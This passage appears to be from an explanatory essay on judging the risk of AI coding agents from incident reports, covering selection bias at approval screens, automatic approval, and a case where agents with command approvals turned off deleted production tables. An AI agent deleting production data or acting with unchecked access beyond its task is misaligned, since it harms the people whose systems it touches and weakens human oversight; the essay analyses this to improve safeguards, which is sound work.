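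Incident reports don't reveal what share of harmful commands people catch at an approval screen, because they cover only the commands that people let through. Suppose 1,000 harmful commands reach the screen. If people refuse 136 of them (13.6%), 864 go ahead, and some of those lead to reports. If people refuse 900 (90%), only 100 go ahead. The number of reports would differ, but it also depends on how many harmful commands reached the screen.

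The same problem affects the count of automatic approvals. In Zhong and colleagues' collection, 80 reports (28%) involved automatic approval, but that share alone doesn't show how dangerous it is to turn approvals off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with all permission checks off. If the same share applied to every product and period in the collection, sessions with automatic approval would produce reports only slightly more often than other sessions.

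That comparison is too rough to show that approvals are useless. The collection covers 13 harnesses and begins well before Anthropic's measurement, people may not mention their settings when they report a loss, and users who turn approvals off may do so mainly on machines where little can go wrong. The 80 reports alone also can't establish that automatic approval raises the risk. That would require knowing how many sessions ended well with automatic approval and how many ended well without it.

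*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes a near miss of a kind the collections leave out. Three developers on a team had turned off approval for their agents' individual commands because the requests interrupted their work. Their machines held credentials that could reach production databases. While helping to fix bugs, two of the agents deleted tables from production systems.

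No data was lost. Both were temporary tables that the developers had recently created and planned to rebuild, and a later review found that the deletions matched the work they had requested. But the harness could not distinguish a temporary table from the table of customer orders. As in the worst cases, the agents had the same access and no checkpoint, and the outcome depended on which table the task happened to involve.

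If approvals had been turned on and someone had refused both deletions, the refusals would have counted as false alarms. So a team judging a checkpoint has to consider what the agent could have done with the same permissions on another day, as well as what happened in the cases the checkpoint stopped. Salomon and colleagues recommend read-only access to production by default, with temporary permission and a separate approval for changes to the structure of a live database. They work for a security company and can't release the underlying records, so their account illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

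Reports can also contain factual errors. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of the 253 incidents they first collected, usually changing a number, a date or the name of a model. Two conflicted with their sources. In one, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television series, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

The number of reports isn't a reliable measure of how dangerous agents are. Wang and colleagues' catalogue contains 63 incidents from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. Agents may have become more dangerous, but more people were also using them, and journalists had more reason to look for such stories.

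A team can collect some of the missing evidence by recording refusals, interruptions and reversed actions along with its losses. Railway's 48-hour window for reversing deletions makes this easy. Each deletion that a customer reverses is either a mistake or a change of mind, and some would have been permanent before the window covered the API. If customers reversed 5 of every 1,000 deletions that agents made, 0.5% would be a first estimate of the harm rate needed for the expected-loss rule.
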